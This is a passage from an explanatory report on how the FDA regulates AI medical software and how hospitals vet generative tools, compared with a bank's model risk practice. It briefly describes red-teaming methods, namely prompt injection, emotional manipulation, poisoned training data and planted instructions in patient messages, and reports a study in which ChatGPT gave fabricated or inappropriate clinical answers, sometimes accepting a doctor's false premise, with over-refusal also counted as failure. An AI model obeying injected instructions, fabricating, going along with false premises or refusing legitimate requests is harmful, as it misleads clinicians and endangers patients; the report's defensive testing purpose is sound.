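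Congress excluded some software from the definition in 2016, and the FDA interprets the exclusion for tools that help clinicians make decisions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Two legal notes, Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), give the four conditions. The software must meet all of them:

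- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

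A tool that suggests antibiotics to a doctor and shows the guideline behind each suggestion could meet all four conditions. If it gives the same advice directly to a patient, it fails the third. Software that looks for bleeding on brain scans fails the first, however clearly it shows the basis for its findings.

The FDA relaxed its reading of the third condition in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. It also removed its discussion of how far the software automates the decision and how urgent the decision is. Both factors affect whether a doctor checks a recommendation. A doctor with half a minute to choose a treatment may follow the software without reading its reasons.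 Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* notes that the January documents do not expressly change the FDA's approach to AI, but more AI tools may now reach hospitals without FDA review.

### The testing evidence for an AI device

The FDA's main advice on testing AI devices is a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The agency recommends that makers describe the model and its data, test the model on data they did not use to build it, and report how well it works for different patient groups. *AI as health care*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds that developers should address bias early and monitor performance after release.

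Results by group matter because a product can perform well on average and still be dangerously weak for some patients. Suppose software that examines photographs of skin finds 184 of 200 melanomas, or 92%. If only ten of those melanomas were on dark skin and the software found six, its rate for those patients is 60%. Ten cases are too few to measure that rate well, so the maker would need more photographs of melanomas on dark skin before claiming that the product works for everyone.

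The draft covers attacks under cybersecurity, including poisoned training data and inputs altered to mislead a model. The FDA wants makers to show that their security controls work, but it does not ask for a red-team exercise like the invented bank's, with attack families and matching honest tasks.

The draft was on the FDA's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Until the FDA finalises the draft, makers can use it to see what the agency is thinking, but it is labelled "Not for implementation".

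### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes a device may need a new FDA review. It can use a predetermined change control plan to ask the FDA to approve certain future changes along with the device. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, describes the plan as a document that specifies the changes and how the manufacturer will assess them.

King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* dates the final guidance on these plans to December 2024. The FDA issued a new edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the first plans emerged as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

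Take an invented company whose software flags bleeding on brain scans. It expects hospitals to buy new scanners, so it wants to retrain the software twice a year. Its plan has the three parts that the FDA recommends:

- Description of modifications: the company may retrain the software on scans from new scanner models. The purpose and users stay the same.
- Modification protocol: it tests each new version on 400 scans with bleeding and 400 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data. The lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity (the share of bleeds that the software finds) must be above 88%, with no more than 48 false alarms.
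- Impact assessment: it explains the benefits and risks of the changes. For example, a version that finds more bleeds might also raise more false alarms and distract radiologists from other patients.

The first update finds 372 of the 400 bleeds, or 93%, with an interval of 90% to 95%, and raises 36 false alarms. The company can release it without another submission. The second finds 352, or 88%, with an interval of 84% to 91%. That version fails, so customers stay on the previous one. If the company later wants the software to detect skull fractures, it needs a new review, because the plan covers only scanners.

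The plan should also limit how often the company may reuse the same 800 scans, for the same reason the invented bank keeps fresh questions for its retests. Hospitals also need to know when the version changes, because a radiologist who has learned the old version's typical mistakes may not expect the new one's. RAPS (2024), an outlet for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA added a section on version control to the final guidance.

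This approach works best when the maker controls the change and can predict its effects, so it is poorly suited to cases where an outside vendor replaces a language model.

### Generative AI in devices

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI device, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, seems to contradict this. It describes a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as having a supervised language-model function. The disagreement may be over what to call the product, because Innolitics also describes it as a conversation built around a fixed protocol.

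In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for comments and expressly sets no expectations. The paper would rate a function on two scales, how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. In the FDA's examples, as reported by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, although both are only advice. When the software acts without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A maker couldn't lower the rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction.

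The FDA is considering ten areas of testing, one of which contains its clearest reference to adversarial testing. Innolitics reports that this area covers adversarial prompting, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and conversations that drift outside the product's purpose. Refusing too many legitimate requests also counts as a failure, as it did in the bank's exercise. Makers would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, rather than the language model alone. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that makers would set the methods and acceptance criteria before testing.

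Makers would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. They could run the product on past patients' data, or run it alongside clinicians with its output hidden, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. They could also have trained actors play patients or have clinicians judge real cases. Riskier products might need a study that follows patients forward in time.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA has not addressed how makers should derive their acceptance criteria. Covington notes that the agency also does not say how much evidence each level of risk would need. A maker could therefore agree with everything in the FDA's paper and still not know whether a chest-pain adviser that wrongly reassures one patient in 500 is good enough.

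The most contentious question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which has a commercial interest in cheaper approvals, strongly favours this. It argues that tests before release capture one version at one moment and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The objection to relying on monitoring is stronger here than at the bank, because monitoring may detect a missed heart attack only after the patient has died. Monitoring also has to be done well. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working properly but that in her experience "that's not always happening". Lenz says the FDA has made similar offers for other devices but has been reluctant to accept the trade in practice.

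Formal rules for generative AI devices may be a long way off. Taylor reports that the FDA plans to draft generative AI guidance in fiscal 2027, and Covington warned in August that a formal policy could take months or years.

### The credibility of AI in drug decisions

Drug companies also use AI to produce evidence for the FDA. The agency decides about the drug, but it needs to know how far it can trust the model behind the evidence. It proposed a method for judging this in another January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The method applies when AI produces information that supports a regulatory decision about a product (Craven, *AI in drug development*, 2025). Covington still described the document as a draft in late August 2026.

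Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, summarises it as a process of seven steps. The company:

1. states the question that the model will help answer
2. defines the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will be available
3. assesses the model risk
4. plans how to show that the output is credible enough for that use
5. carries out the plan
6. documents the results, including any departures from the plan
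7. decides whether the model is adequate.

Model risk here combines the model's influence with the consequence of a wrong decision. Influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence. The FDA gives the example of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. A company wants to use a model to predict which trial participants are at low risk, so that they can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for observation. If nothing else informs that choice, the model's influence is high. The consequence of an error is also serious, because a participant the model wrongly classifies as low risk could have the reaction at home. In another example, software checks how full vials of an injectable drug are. The company also measures a sample of vials by other means, so the software has less influence.

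The bank notion of materiality looks similar at first, but the two methods measure different things.

| Question | Bank guidance (SR 26-2) | FDA draft |
|---|---|---|
| How much depends on the model? | Exposure, often the size of the affected portfolio | Influence compared with other evidence |
| What is at stake? | Purpose, such as meeting regulatory requirements or managing financial risk | Harm that could follow from a wrong decision |
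| Does the model's complexity affect the rating? | Yes, as inherent risk | No; model risk comes from the decision rather than the model itself |

The FDA's method gives much less weight to size. A trial with 40 participants is small compared with a bank's $20 billion mortgage portfolio, but one wrong prediction in the trial could kill someone. Applied to the fee assistant, the FDA's method would focus on the consequences for a customer who receives a wrong answer, which a measure of exposure would barely reflect.

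The method also shows why having an employee approve refunds lowers the risk. The bank's own records then inform each decision, so the assistant has less influence over it.

If a model proves inadequate in the last step, the FDA suggests the company could add other evidence, test more rigorously, introduce controls, change the model or give up that use. A bank has similar choices when it returns a project. One advantage of the FDA's version is that the company defines the decision before it rates the model, which makes it harder to apply a good result from one use to another.

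### When the hospital holds the only gate

Many generative tools in hospitals fall outside FDA review, such as AI scribes, which listen to appointments and draft the doctor's notes, and tools that draft replies to patients' messages. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most companies are concentrating on such administrative uses until the FDA clarifies what it wants. Adding functions can bring a tool under review. For example, a scribe that only records what the patient said may not be a medical device, but one that also suggests a diagnosis might be.

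A hospital committee then decides whether the tool is good enough. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in September 2025. They advise hospitals to set up formal governance, protect patients' data, assess risk and bias, train staff, monitor quality and report safety incidents confidentially. The American Medical Association, the largest association of US doctors, issued a governance toolkit the same year. It recommends making an executive accountable, forming a working group and vetting vendors before purchase. Neither the guidance nor the toolkit sets an error rate that a scribe must meet, so the committee has to choose its own.

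Suppose a hospital wants an AI scribe to draft notes for 1,500 appointments a week. With patients' consent, clinicians compare 200 draft notes with recordings and find a wrong or missing medicine in four of them, or 2%. At that rate, about 30 drafts a week would contain such an error. If doctors corrected two thirds of these before signing, ten a week would still enter patients' records. The next doctor may then copy the incorrect medicine list into her own note, and a pharmacist may rely on it.

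The committee could make the scribe take medicine names and doses from the prescribing system and highlight any that differ from its transcript. It could also keep recordings for a short time so that doctors can check disputed passages. Before release, a small red team might play a patient who mentions a relative's medicine, changes his story halfway through or reads out instructions meant for the software. For a tool that drafts replies, the team should add messages that hide an emergency in a routine request, such as a billing question that mentions chest pain in the last line.

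Owens says that academic medical centres such as hers examine AI tools thoroughly. A small rural hospital may have nobody with the time or skill to do the same, and may have to rely mostly on the vendor's sales documents. Similar hospitals could share test cases, though each would still need to try the tool with its own record system and patients.

### How often ChatGPT failed clinicians' tests

For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 people, including clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical specialists. The teams used realistic clinical cases to look for answers that were unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or that violated privacy. Six reviewers with medical training then reassessed the answers.

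The teams tried the study's 376 prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access. The researchers later ran them on GPT-4o, bringing the total to 1,504 answers. They judged 20.1% of the answers inappropriate, with rates of 25.8% for GPT-3.5, 16.0% for GPT-4, 17.8% for GPT-4 with internet access and 20.4% for GPT-4o. The review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* reports that invented statements accounted for 51.3% of the inappropriate answers, or roughly one in ten of all answers.

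The participants were trying to make ChatGPT fail, and "inappropriate" includes faults that might never injure anyone, so these figures do not mean that it harmed one patient in five. According to the review, indirect questions in an assertive tone were especially effective at producing invented statements about complex topics. This matters for hospitals because a busy doctor might easily write that way. She might ask which dose to use for a condition that the patient does not have, and the model may answer without correcting her mistake.

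Of the prompts that GPT-3.5 answered appropriately, 21.5% received an inappropriate answer from a newer model. A hospital that retested only the prompts its old version had failed would miss all of these new faults. GPT-4o's overall rate of inappropriate answers was higher than GPT-4's, although with 376 prompts each, some of that difference may be due to chance.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so even the newest model in the study is far behind those of late 2026, and a hospital can't use the rates to predict how often a current product will fail. The prompts are still a useful starting point for a hospital's own tests, but they are public, so developers may have trained later models on them. A hospital should also write new cases, ideally from incidents and complaints in its own departments. Seven of the studies in the review used red-teaming, and some of those combined clinicians with computer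 scientists and ethicists. A mixed team makes sense because a pharmacist can recognise a plausible but dangerous dose that a security specialist would miss, while the security specialist knows how to hide an instruction in a patient's message.

### What banks and hospitals could borrow

Shadow deployment would be useful to the invented bank. For two weeks, the assistant could draft an answer to every fee question that reaches the call centre, while customers hear only from staff. The bank would learn how the assistant handles real questions, including rare ones missing from its test set, without misinforming anyone. It would still need a pilot to learn how customers react to the assistant.

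Covington describes an FDA idea for a voluntary master file, in which a model developer would give the agency confidential information about its model and device makers could refer to the file with permission. Banks could also use a version of this, which could save hundreds of them from asking vendors the same questions. However, Innolitics reports that the FDA recognises that developers have limited incentive to disclose.

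Hospitals could borrow the inventory of uses to help them catch changes such as a message-drafting feature that a records vendor turns on in a routine update. They could also adopt effective challenge by giving a pharmacist or safety officer outside the sponsoring department the power to delay a launch. A clinic head who has promised her doctors an AI scribe by June should not decide whether four medicine errors in 200 notes are acceptable.
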